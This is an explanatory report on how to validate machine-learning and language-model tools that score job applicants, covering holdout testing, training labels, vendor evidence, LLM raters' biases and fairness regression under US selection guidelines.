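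Ordinary regression cannot produce a unique set of weights when there are more inputs than people, which is common in machine learning. Tippins and colleagues mention ratios of 30 variables per person, whereas a traditional study might have 30 people per variable. Machine-learning methods handle this by penalising large weights or averaging many simple models. These techniques reduce overfitting but do not eliminate it, and the formula above can no longer be used to estimate how much remains. The only way to measure it is to test the model on people whose data were not used to build it.

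### Testing on people the model has not seen

The call-centre vendor could fit its model to 1,600 past agents and predict the ratings of the remaining 400, called the holdout sample. If the correlation among those 400 is 0.20, the true figure plausibly lies between 0.10 and 0.29. Cross-validation uses all 2,000 records for testing. The vendor divides the agents into, say, five groups of 400, fits the model to four groups, predicts the ratings of the fifth, and repeats this until every agent has a prediction from a model fitted without that agent's record.

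Vendors can spoil either test by using it too often. Suppose an analyst builds 50 worthless models, tries each on the same 400 agents and reports the best. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best one will show a correlation of about 0.11, which is statistically significant for 400 people. Tippins and colleagues call this kind of picking after the fact a suspect practice. Vendors can avoid it by holding back a final group of people and testing one chosen model on them once.

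A random split also puts ratings from the same supervisors in both the training and holdout samples. If one harsh supervisor runs the night shift, and applications show who asked for nights, the model can learn to predict that supervisor's low ratings and will look accurate in the holdout sample too. The model is less likely to pass by accident when tested at a different site or on agents who joined later, so the company learns more from those tests.

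Even a flawless holdout test shows only that the model works for people the company hired. Suppose that performance depends equally on experience and warmth, that the two are unrelated among applicants, and that the company has been hiring the top tenth on the sum of both. Among the people hired, experience and warmth will have a correlation of about −0.71, because anyone hired with little experience must have been very warm. A model that includes experience but not warmth will then give experience less than a third of its proper weight. The holdout test can't detect this error because the holdout sample has the same distortion. The error appears only when the company uses the model on ordinary applicants.

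Applicants also have reasons to present themselves differently from staff who fill in a form for a research project, and many can now ask a chatbot to write their résumé. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) is generally favourable to these tools, but lists as an open question whether AI-written answers will make scores less valid. A model trained on résumés from 2021 may have relied on differences in writing quality that have since disappeared.

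The best available check is a predictive study in which neither recruiters nor supervisors see the scores, though the company still won't learn how the applicants it rejects would have performed in the job.

### What the training label records

Under section 14B(2), a criterion should represent "critical or important job duties, work behaviors or work outcomes". Only some common training labels satisfy this.

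| Training label | Can it serve as a criterion under the Guidelines? | What the model may learn instead of good work |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | Yes, if a study of the job shows that it is appropriate | Supervisors' tastes |
| Length of service | Yes, if the employer shows why it matters there | Who has few other job offers |
| Calls handled, or errors | Yes, on the same condition | Who rushes, or who gets the easy shifts |
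| Results in training | Yes, if the employer shows that the training is relevant | Who is good at courses |
| Past hiring decision | No, because it comes before any work | Recruiters' preferences |
| Recruiter's click on a profile | No, for the same reason | What catches a recruiter's eye |

Length of service can mislead even when it is an acceptable label. An agent whom the company promoted after eight months may look the same in the data as one it fired after eight months. Agents who joined last spring haven't had time to stay a year, so an analyst has to leave them out or use a method that accounts for employment that is still continuing. If the analyst marks them as not having stayed, the model will give lower scores for whatever is typical of recent applicants.

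Past hiring decisions are a tempting training label because a company has one for every applicant, including those it rejected. A model trained on them learns to reproduce the recruiters' decisions. Campion reports that machine scores agree with trained human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, with a correlation of about 0.60. This agreement is useful evidence if the employer claims only that software can do the recruiters' scoring for less money, but it is often presented as if it showed validity.

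Suppose the model's scores correlate 0.60 with recruiters' ratings, and the ratings correlate 0.20 with later performance. The correlation between the scores and performance could then mathematically be anything from −0.66 to 0.90. If the scores contain no information about performance beyond what is in the ratings, it is 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12. A vendor that reports only the 0.60 has therefore given almost no evidence of how well the scores predict performance.

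A model trained on recruiters' decisions can also make better decisions than the recruiters. Recruiters get tired and contradict themselves, and a model fitted to thousands of their decisions averages much of that out. But it keeps their consistent mistakes along with their consistent good judgments. So Campion says that for résumé scoring of this kind, the past decisions must have been valid enough. Few companies will know whether theirs were, and a company that does know already has performance data it could have used as the label instead.

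Clicks are a worse criterion because the software affects them. Recruiters mostly open the profiles near the top of the list. If the vendor then retrains the model on those clicks, it is treating a result of the earlier ranking as evidence that the ranking was good. The scores then influence the criterion, and the Guidelines tell employers to prevent this.

### Job analysis when there are thousands of inputs

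A traditional test might measure five abilities, and a psychologist can link each one to the tasks in a job analysis. A model that analyzes interview transcripts may use several thousand words and phrases. Campion thinks a manager can still understand them by spending a couple of hours on the list. If there are 5,000 phrases, two hours leaves less than a second and a half for each, which is enough time to notice an alarming phrase but hardly enough to judge whether it is relevant to the job.

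The linking makes more sense at a higher level. The company can use the job analysis to decide which information the model may use, such as answers to questions about dealing with customers, but not photographs or university names. It can then have experienced agents review groups of phrases that the model treats alike. In one study that Campion describes, the words that counted in a customer-service exercise included "apologize", "resolve" and "discount", and an agent could immediately tell whether those belong in a good reply.

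Job analysis also helps the employer choose a sound criterion for the study. This is the use of job analysis that the Guidelines insist on, and companies often skip it. Tippins and colleagues report that many publishers of tests, old and new, use one standard list of competencies for every client, with no close link to what people in the job do. The list often leaves out things the vendor's test doesn't measure. They also note that many experts regard O*NET, the US Labor Department's public database of occupations, as a starting point rather than a finished job analysis.

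Language models can draft a job analysis from a job description in seconds. A description of the call-centre job is likely to mention "passion for customers" but may not mention that agents spend much of the day searching three databases while dealing with angry callers. *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, from the SIOP Foundation and the CHRO Association, a group of chief human resources officers, covers this use and calls for experts to review what the model produces, a step that a company in a hurry will be inclined to skip.

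### Scoring a sample of the work

Tippins and colleagues observed that developers of AI-based tests often use content evidence only to supplement a criterion-related study, or not at all. Yet content evidence is well suited to AI-scored job simulations. For example, a company that hires agents for text chat can give applicants a customer's complaint and ask them to type a reply, a task that closely resembles the job. The cost of reading thousands of replies used to be the obstacle, but a model can read them cheaply, and Campion counts scoring such simulations among the most useful contributions of these models.

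Even if the task resembles the job, the score also has to reflect how good the reply is. A model that has learned to look for "apologize" might give a high mark to "I apologize for nothing". The company can check by having experienced agents mark a fresh set of replies without seeing the model's scores, then comparing the two sets of marks. It can also write bad replies that contain words typical of good ones and see whether the model gives them low scores.

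An employer could use the Guidelines' rule on prior experience to defend a résumé score that counted only months spent answering customers' calls. An overall "match" score from 1 to 100 is much harder to defend this way, because nobody can say what it is a sample of.

What an employer calls a score also affects the evidence it needs. One early study that Campion discusses scored leadership from applicants' descriptions of their accomplishments, using words such as "project", "board" and "military". Under the Guidelines, an employer can't validate a measure of leadership mainly by its content. Those words indicate experience, but someone who served on a board may not have led anything. An employer could perhaps defend the score as a record of relevant experience if the job requires that experience, but it would need performance data to call the score a measure of leadership.

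### Inferring personality from speech

Several vendors and researchers have used models to estimate traits such as conscientiousness from what people say in an interview. They usually test these estimates by comparing them with a personality questionnaire that the same people filled in. Campion reviews these studies and concludes that the estimates and the questionnaire scores correlate, but that researchers had not yet shown that the machine's personality scores predict job performance. Under the Guidelines, an employer would need evidence that they do.

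The comparison with questionnaires is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tippins and colleagues point out that extraverted applicants may simply say more, which gives the software more keywords associated with other traits. A talkative applicant could then score high on intelligence and conscientiousness too. A careful study would check that the conscientiousness score correlates more strongly with measured conscientiousness than with measured extraversion, and that it correlates more strongly with measured conscientiousness than a plain word count does.

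*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a study of an interviewing chatbot, goes further than most studies by testing whether its scores predict work-related outcomes beyond what a self-report questionnaire predicts. It found some support for this, particularly for scores from language models without any task-specific training. Short answers with little context limited the accuracy, so an employer should not treat a trait score from a two-sentence answer as equal to one from a long conversation. A company relying on this evidence would still need results for its own kind of job.

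The evidence for analysing faces is weaker than the evidence for analysing words. Research summarised by Campion suggests that facial features and tone of voice add little to prediction, and few reputable vendors still sell such products. Tippins and colleagues mention one vendor that dropped facial analysis because it contributed too little. They also ask how such software would treat people whose faces have been changed by injury, disability or medication. An employer can't answer that question through construct validation unless someone can say which job-related trait the software was supposed to measure from the face.

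### What an explanation of a model can prove

A common method, SHAP, splits the gap between one applicant's score and the average score into a contribution from each input. In the call centre's two-input model, suppose the average applicant has two years of experience and two short-lived jobs, and scores 46. The applicant with three years of experience and one short-lived job scores 56. Of the extra 10 points, 4 come from the additional year of experience and 6 from having one fewer short-lived job.

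Each input's contribution to a score is easy to calculate when the score is a weighted sum. In a complex model with overlapping inputs, the contributions depend on which inputs the analyst holds fixed while changing others, and two reasonable choices can give different answers. Campion argues that the "black box" worry is exaggerated because there is some way to see what any type of model scores and how much each part counts. Four years earlier, Tippins and colleagues wrote that they knew of no breakthrough in explaining complex predictions in hiring.

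Campion is right that employers have more tools for explaining a score than the phrase "black box" implies, and human interviewers can't list the exact weights behind their judgments either. But an explanation only describes the model. It can show that the score depends on short-lived jobs, but not that having held such jobs makes someone a worse agent. Explanations are most useful for finding problems. If one shows that a postcode or the résumé's file format contributes heavily to the score, the company has learned something that no correlation would have revealed.

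A language model can also generate a written justification for its rating, but that text is also model output and need not describe how the model produced the rating. Changing one detail of the résumé and having the model rate it again is a better test.

### Retraining and silent updates

Employers traditionally repeated a validity study when the job or the applicants changed, the test leaked or the evidence was very old. Tippins and colleagues report that many vendors of AI tools favour refreshing their models often, sometimes after each person takes the assessment. Vendors call such models dynamic. Frequent refreshing lets a model follow real changes in the work, but it also risks fitting the model to chance variation in the data.

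Small revisions to a model can change which applicants pass. Suppose two versions produce scores that correlate 0.90, and the top tenth of applicants pass under each. About three in ten of the people who pass under one version would fail under the other. An applicant rejected before a revision might have got an interview after it with the same résumé, and the company would have to explain why.

If a vendor updates its model weekly, a strict reading of the Guidelines would require a new report every week, because a study's evidence covers only the weights it tested. A more workable arrangement is to freeze the model for a hiring season, record the model version with every score, and keep a fixed set of past applications with known outcomes. Before anyone uses a new version, the vendor can run it on that set and check for changes in accuracy and in who passes.

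Some updates leave the vendor's scoring model unchanged. If a supplier replaces the speech-to-text software, the model will receive different words, perhaps especially for applicants with strong accents. A company that builds its own tool on a commercial language model faces the same risk when the provider modifies or retires that model. A contract can require notice of such changes, and rerunning the fixed set every month would catch some unannounced ones.

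### SIOP's 2023 recommendations

SIOP's *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection* (2023) rests on five criteria that SIOP treated as minimal requirements in an earlier statement. For the call centre, these criteria would mean roughly the following.

1. **Scores should be fair and unbiased.** The company has to compare groups' scores with their later performance as well as comparing their pass rates.
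2. **Content and scoring should clearly relate to the job.** A good correlation with supervisors' ratings would not excuse the points for theology.
3. **Scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome.** Agreement with recruiters doesn't satisfy this, and neither does accuracy on the agents used in the fitting.
4. **Scores should be consistent and should measure job-related characteristics.** An applicant who records a second interview a week later should get a similar score.
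5. **Developers should document every step and decision so that others can verify and audit the work.** This includes the models they tried and dropped.

The second and third criteria together effectively settle the biodata argument by requiring an employer to have both a prediction that holds up and a connection to the job. None of the five criteria sets a numerical threshold.

The fifth criterion addresses a problem that Tippins and colleagues considered especially serious in AI-based tools. They wanted developers to say how they cleaned the data and handled missing values, whether they chose the algorithm in advance, and whether an outsider could reproduce the result. These questions are ordinary for a research paper, but a vendor may regard the answers as trade secrets.

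Landers and Behrend (2023) set out a broader framework in *Auditing the AI Auditors*. Its 12 components cover the model (its data, design, features and outputs), how people understand and describe it, and matters that apply throughout the audit, such as respect for the people affected and the quality of the research behind each claim. According to Purdue University's *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to use the framework during development and independent auditors to use it afterwards. It would apply to any system that makes meaningful recommendations about how to treat people.

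Requiring a sound research design is a valuable addition to a list of properties that a score should have. For example, a vendor might claim that its tool cut a client's staff turnover by a third, when the client introduced the tool in a year of rising unemployment and people everywhere were quitting less. Inspecting the model would not reveal that the job market could explain the drop.

### Language models that nobody trained on the job

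A language model that rates résumés from a written instruction has no weights fitted to the employer's staff, so it can't have overfitted to them. This and the software's speed make a criterion-related study unusually easy, so the call centre has little excuse for skipping one. It could have the model rate the original applications of all 2,000 past agents and correlate those ratings with the supervisors' ratings.

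The result would be meaningful only if the company took a few precautions. The files must contain only what the company knew when each person applied, since a later note such as "now team leader" would reveal how the person had done. If someone tries 50 versions of the instruction and keeps the best, that version may have won by chance, as with the 50 worthless models, so it must be tested on a new group of agents. The company should also have the model rate each résumé several times, because the average of five ratings may predict better than the single rating a real applicant would get.

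Campion advises against letting laypeople score applicants with language models at this stage of research, and thinks these models are unlikely to work as well as ones built for the purpose. That comparison could easily become outdated as language models improve. The advice has a firmer basis, because a manager who types a question into a chatbot usually has no job analysis, no criterion and no record of what the model was told.

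Researchers have begun to test language models as judges of finished work. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compares ratings by several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with individual and pooled human ratings of 744 pieces of text-based work, using the consensus of outside experts as the benchmark. That benchmark is sensible when experts can read the work itself, but it would be a poor one for résumés, because the experts would also be guessing about future performance.

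Professional guidance supports using language models to write tests more readily than using them to mark applicants. Campion lists writing test and interview questions among the uses most organisations should consider, as long as experts check the questions, and the CHRO Association's guide adds pilot testing. A call centre could ask a model for 50 customer complaints, have its agents remove the unrealistic ones, and try the rest on current staff before any applicant sees them. If the call centre also wants the model to mark the replies, its agents will first have to mark a few hundred themselves.

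## How well do machine-learning scores predict job performance?

Suppose a vendor tells the call centre that its score correlates 0.24 with job performance. The call centre should compare that figure with what interviews and ordinary tests achieve, rather than with a perfect correlation of 1, because no selection method comes close to 1.

### What conventional methods achieve

For more than twenty years, most psychologists took that comparison from a 1998 summary of meta-analyses by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, the same Hunter whose testimony failed to persuade the court in *Atlas Paper Box*. Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised the estimates in 2022, mostly downwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new figures side by side:

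| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | About one setting in ten falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

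These are correlations with overall job performance, corrected for inconsistency in how employers measure it.

The older estimates were too high mainly because of the other common correction, for restricted range. Usually only predictive studies report how much hiring narrowed the range of scores, so meta-analysts took the amount of narrowing from those studies and applied it to the rest. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and because employers had hired the workers in them by other means, the range had usually narrowed very little. If a concurrent study finds a correlation of 0.25, an analyst who assumes that applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' will raise it to 0.36, when 0.25 may have been about right.

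Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend no range correction unless the analyst has a sound basis for one. Critics object that most of the revised estimates are hardly corrected for range, so the true values could be somewhat higher. A software buyer is still better off with the revised figures, because most vendors also test their scores on current employees.

Among conventional methods, a résumé ranker is most like empirically keyed biodata, one of the few methods whose estimate went up. A machine-scored video interview is most like a structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions. The last column of the table shows that even structured interviews predict poorly in some workplaces, which is a reason not to rely on a single good result.

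Readers of the 2022 paper asked how newer tools would compare. Sackett and colleagues also wanted to know, but in 2023 they were still waiting for enough studies.

### Reproducing human judgments

Researchers first worked on getting software to score people as humans do, which is easier than predicting job performance. Campion and colleagues did this in 2016 with written accomplishments, and others later did it with open-ended answers from assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks. As with résumé scoring, agreement between software and human scores does not show that the software's scores predict performance.

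Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models to score personality from interviewees' words, voices and facial movements. They collected mock interviews from 1,073 students and online workers in three samples, each with its own questions. Some models predicted how interviewees described themselves on a questionnaire, and others predicted how people who watched the videos rated them. On interviews from samples the models had not been trained on, the scores correlated 0.37 on average with the observers' ratings but only 0.07 with the self-descriptions.

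Another 99 people completed two interviews. For models trained on observers' ratings, the correlation between the first and second scores averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.70 for extraversion to 0.23 for emotional stability. When the researchers scored the two interviews with models trained on different samples, the emotional stability scores correlated 0.05. Two vendors could each train a model in a reasonable way, call the result "emotional stability", and give the same applicant almost unrelated scores.

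This study measured only academic outcomes, because its participants were not applying for jobs. Correlations between conscientiousness scores and results on the ACT, a college admission test, ranged from 0.09 to 0.22. None of the personality scores significantly predicted college grades. Grades are arguably more like job performance than a single test is, because they depend on years of sustained work.

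### Video interviews with real applicants

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) includes the job performance data that most of this research lacks. It examined a product of HireVue, a large seller of video interviews that employed four of the paper's five authors. Thirty trained evaluators rated real applicants' answers on 15 competencies, such as problem solving and composure, with at least two evaluators for each answer. The models learned to predict the average rating from the transcript alone.

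The models' scores correlated 0.66 on average with the evaluators' ratings. Among applicants who took the same competency assessment twice, the two scores correlated 0.72. That correlation is good for an interview, but if an employer passed only the top tenth of applicants, about half of those who passed the first time would miss the cutoff the second time.

The researchers then compared applicants' average competency scores with measures of their performance in five organisations. The uncorrected correlation was 0.24. If the performance measures were about as inconsistent as supervisors' ratings typically are, the corrected correlation would be about 0.33. This is lower than the 0.42 for structured interviews but well above the 0.19 for unstructured interviews, which many employers would otherwise use. The models were trained on interview ratings, so they could not have overfit the performance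 data.

This is respectable evidence for the average score, but the separate competency scores have less support. Scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 with each other on average. The communication score correlated more strongly with the other competency scores (0.74) than with human ratings of communication. A recruiter who rejects someone for a low "composure" score may mostly be rejecting them for how well they communicate.

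An employer outside the five organisations would also have to show that the result applies to its own jobs. The same paper studied how the competency scores relate to each other in 34 organisational samples, so performance data were evidently much harder to get than scores.

### What vendors publish

HireVue tells customers that its interview scores correlate between 0.55 and 0.74 with trained evaluators' ratings, and between 0.25 and 0.49 with "various job-related outcomes". The first range is the same as in the 2024 study, but the second starts just above that study's average of 0.24. Statistical corrections, additional studies or different outcomes could explain the higher figures, and a buyer should ask HireVue which does. A corrected correlation of 0.49 with supervisors' ratings at one company would be weak evidence that the scores predict whether the call centre's own agents will stay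 for a year.

HireVue also reports that its game-based cognitive assessments correlate between 0.51 and 0.67 with an older cognitive ability test. Such tests correlate about 0.31 with job performance. If the games predict performance only through what they share with the test, they would correlate between 0.16 and 0.21 with performance. In a newer meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite, the correlation between cognitive tests and performance is 0.23, which would lower the range for the games to 0.12 to 0.15.

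Few outsiders have checked vendors' claims that their scores predict job performance. Hickman and colleagues noted that vendors of automated interviews often claim that their scores are reliable, unbiased and predictive of job performance, although little published evidence supported this in 2021. The best-known survey of vendors, by Raghavan and colleagues in 2020, covered 18 of them. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) points out that this survey evaluated the vendors' public claims about bias, so a vendor could do well in it even if its scores did not predict job performance.

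### When the score changes but the applicant does not

Outsiders without performance data can still check whether a score is consistent. Rhea and colleagues tested two products this way in 2021, Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality from a résumé or a social media profile. They submitted materials from 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University and changed details that should not affect the scores.

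Crystal often gave different scores to the same résumé depending on whether it arrived as a PDF or as plain text. Its scores from résumés and from the same people's LinkedIn profiles correlated between 0.23 and 0.53, depending on the trait. Adding a link to the person's LinkedIn page to an otherwise identical résumé changed Humantic AI's scores so much that the correlation between the two versions was 0.08 for extraversion and at most 0.69 for any trait. The researchers ran those versions about four months apart, but the delay probably explains little of the difference, since scores for identical résumés run a month apart correlated at least 0.96.

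Psychologists often want a reliability of at least 0.90 before using a test to make decisions about individuals. The reason is partly arithmetic:

observed correlation with performance = correlation for a perfectly consistent score × √(reliability)

If a perfectly consistent version of a score would correlate 0.30 with performance, a reliability of 0.23 reduces this to about 0.14. The formula assumes that the inconsistency is random, which favors the score in this case because file format may be related to age, occupation or how much help someone had with an application. If it is, the same kinds of people would lose points every time.

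A score that measures the wrong thing is not valid, even if it is consistent. Rhea and colleagues describe a test in which the journalist Hilke Schellmann spoke only German or Chinese to an automated phone interviewer and still received a score for English competency. The software might well have given her the same score on a second try, but that score still would not have measured her English.

### Language models as raters

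Recruiters can now get a score without a vendor by pasting a résumé or transcript into a general-purpose language model. The number of studies of these models has grown quickly, but most compare the model's output with human ratings or with a ranking the researchers built.

*Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared the marks that language models and human raters gave the same interview transcripts. For tone and politeness, GPT-4 Turbo's average mark was 3.38 and the humans' was 3.35, but agreement on individual transcripts was only 0.44. For fluency, it was 0.21. A model can match the human average and still put the wrong people at the top. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old and newer models may do considerably better, but employers should still be suspicious of a comparison that reports only averages.

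*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) avoids human raters by generating pairs of résumés in which one applicant is more qualified by design. The models sometimes chose the less qualified applicant or declined to choose, and they did worst when the two résumés were similar, as they often are near a cutoff. Results also depended on which model had written the résumés. The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini, which did 16% worse on résumés written by Claude than on those written by Gemini.

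The paper calls its measure "criterion validity", but the criterion is the researchers' own judgement of who is more qualified, not later job performance. Some qualifications predict performance very poorly. If the better résumé in each pair were the one with more years of experience, a model could choose correctly every time and, going by Sackett's figures, still predict almost nothing about performance. The test is still worth running, since a model that can't recognise the stronger of two résumés is unlikely to do well in a harder test.

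Wording can also affect a score. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a simple check in which a language model rates a confident and a hedged version of the same interview answer, each from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. For most jobs, a difference between the two ratings would be construct-irrelevant variance, because "I think the server failed" and "the server failed" convey the same technical knowledge. An employer hiring for sales might reasonably argue that confidence is part of the work, but it should have a job analysis to support this.

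### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write the résumés that other language models score. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write new versions of each and then compare versions of the same résumé.

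Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. After controlling for writing quality, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. Results were more mixed when models compared their own résumés with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own over those of two other models, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

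Such a bias might barely show up in a validity study. Suppose a score correlates 0.30 with performance, and half of the applicants then gain one standard deviation because they happened to use the right chatbot. If their choice of chatbot is unrelated to how well they work, the correlation falls only to about 0.27. But if the employer shortlisted the top tenth of applicants, about 87% of the people on the shortlist would have used that chatbot.

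A study of old résumés, such as those of the call centre's 2,000 past agents, could miss the problem completely if nearly all the agents wrote their own. Its validity coefficient would be accurate for those agents but too high for current applicants.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a model's preference for its own résumés over human ones. One was to tell the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. The other was to combine the model's vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. Across the models, these remedies reduced the preference by between 17% and 63%, so much of it could remain. The researchers used models from 2024 and earlier, so an employer with a newer one should repeat the test. This requires only a few hundred old résumés and a version of each rewritten by the model.

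### The experiment with 70,000 applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large, careful experiment that did not test an AI score, though many people cite it to argue that AI improves hiring.

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines for 43 client accounts. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the rest choose between the two. The AI and the human recruiters followed the same interview guide. Everyone also took a test of English and analytical skills. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview and the test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale and decided whom to hire.

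| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants assigned to each group. They show gains of 12%, 18% and 17%, all very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm's recruiters had not expected these gains. Nearly half had predicted that retention would be worse with the AI interviewer, and only 13% had predicted that it would be better.

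The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that among people who started work, those from the AI interviews were no more likely than the others to stay for a month. More of the AI-interviewed group were still employed at that point because more of them had started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, wrongly reports a 6% retention advantage among people who had accepted an offer and started work. In the paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

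Equal retention is still a fairly good result, because a firm that makes 12% more offers to the same pool of applicants would normally expect the extra hires to be weaker, and these seem not to have been. The paper's later version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. The reasons for leaving were similar in both groups, and about 41% of departures were the employer's decision, mainly because of absence or failed performance checks.

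Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters made more offers after AI interviews because the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and the applicants' answers had more of the features associated with offers in human interviews. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment also changed the recruiter's role. Recruiters who interviewed applicants themselves also judged those interviews, while recruiters who reviewed AI interviews had not conducted them. Some of the extra offers might come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant, which an employer could arrange without AI.

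These findings do not validate a machine-learning score, because the AI asked the questions but did not rate the answers. A vendor whose software also rates the answers can't cite them as evidence that its scores are valid. The transcript analysis doesn't provide that evidence either, because it predicts job offers rather than job performance.

The experiment also covers only one firm and one kind of job, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out. One month is a short time in an industry where up to 60% of staff may leave in a year. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% failed for technical reasons. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the firm had no part in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist.

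### Where the performance data are missing

Evidence indicates that a well-built model for scoring structured interviews can agree with trained raters about as closely as they agree with each other. Its average score can also predict job performance, though somewhat less well than a typical structured interview does. The evidence on predicting performance comes mainly from five organisations and a study by the vendor's own staff, so independent replication would be more useful than another study of agreement with raters.

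Personality scores have weaker support. The study of an interviewing chatbot had encouraging results, but the audits of Humantic AI and Crystal show that commercial products can badly fail a basic check. *Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) extends this research to cognitive ability.

Résumé ranking has the largest gap in validity evidence, although it affects the most applicants. Developers usually measure how well their ranking systems reproduce past matches or attract clicks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* lists one system that raised its click-through conversion rate by 17% in a nine-day online test, and another that improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 17.5 percentage points. These results could be engineering achievements, but they are not evidence of validity.

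Field experiments are becoming more common and could help answer this question if they followed applicants after they were hired. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies interviews that applicants record alone and AI assessment of their answers. That is more relevant here than AI that only conducts interviews, but the paper focuses on how these tools affect applicants and employers during recruitment.

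A direct test of whether the scores predict performance would not be expensive. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some interviews with people whose performance is known, having a language model score the interviews, and comparing the scores with the performance levels. A company that tries this should include average workers, because interviewing only the top and bottom quarters of its performers would make a true correlation of 0.30 look like about 0.39.

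PSG may already have most of the data needed for such a test. Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts for 34,109 applications and matched 4,160 applications with employment records. If 2,000 of the people hired had both a transcript and a productivity record, a language model could score their interviews in an afternoon, and the correlation between scores and productivity would have a margin of error of about 0.04.

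## Does a valid score predict equally well for every group?

A correlation across all of a firm's workers can hide differences between groups. A score might correlate strongly with productivity among men and hardly at all among women. Or it might correlate equally well in both groups but overestimate the productivity of one. People often call both of these problems bias, along with any gap in average scores, but psychologists treat the three as distinct.

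The simplest difference between groups is in their average scores. If each group's scores at the call centre follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, then white applicants, 30% of whom pass at the cutoff of 60, average about 55, and Black applicants, 21% of whom pass, average about 52. The averages alone can't show why the groups differ.

Measurement bias exists when equally capable people from different groups tend to get different scores. A video-interview score would have this bias if its speech-to-text software garbled one regional accent. Researchers look for measurement bias by comparing the scores of people who are equal on the trait being measured. This is hard with a résumé "match" score, because it is unclear what trait the score measures.

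Differential prediction exists when people with the same score perform differently, on average, depending on their group. If the software takes three points off speakers with a particular accent for no good reason, they will do better at work than their scores predict. But if supervisors also mark the accent down, the ratings will be too low as well, and comparing predicted with actual ratings may not reveal the measurement bias.

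The three documents use different words for these things:

| | Guidelines | Standards | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | Not unfair in itself, but can cause adverse impact | A reason to look for bias, not proof of it | Not bias in itself |
| Measurement bias | No separate definition | A lack of fairness | A kind of bias |
| Differential prediction | "Unfairness" | "Predictive bias" | "Predictive bias" |

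Under section 14B(8) of the Uniform Guidelines, an employer should generally investigate whether a selection procedure is unfair to a group if the procedure has adverse impact on that group, the group is a significant part of the labour market and a study is technically feasible. The need to investigate increases with the severity of the adverse impact. The agencies expected these studies mainly from large employers and test developers, since small employers rarely have enough people in one job to conduct them. A software vendor that pools data from many clients is in a much better position to do such a study than most of its clients.

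An employer that finds unfairness may revise or replace the procedure, or keep it and change how it uses the scores so that people's chances of selection are compatible with their chances of doing the job well. If a fairness study isn't feasible, the employer can usually keep using a procedure that is otherwise valid.

### The regression test

The usual test comes from a 1968 study of three colleges by the psychologist Anne Cleary. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, give it as a single equation:

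performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

At the call centre, "group" could be 0 for white agents and 1 for Black agents. Then b₀ and b₁ give the line that relates scores to ratings among white agents. The coefficient b₂ is how much higher or lower the line for Black agents is at a score of zero, and b₃ is how much steeper or flatter it is. If both are zero, the same score predicts the same performance in both groups.

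Suppose b₀ is 40, b₁ is 0.5, b₂ is −4 and b₃ is zero. White agents who scored 60 have an average rating of 40 + 30 = 70, and Black agents who scored 60 have an average of 66. A company that used the white agents' line for everyone would overpredict Black agents' ratings by four points. If b₂ were +4, the same line would underpredict them by four points. Black applicants who scored 52 would then average the same rating as white applicants who scored 60, but a cutoff of 60 would exclude them.

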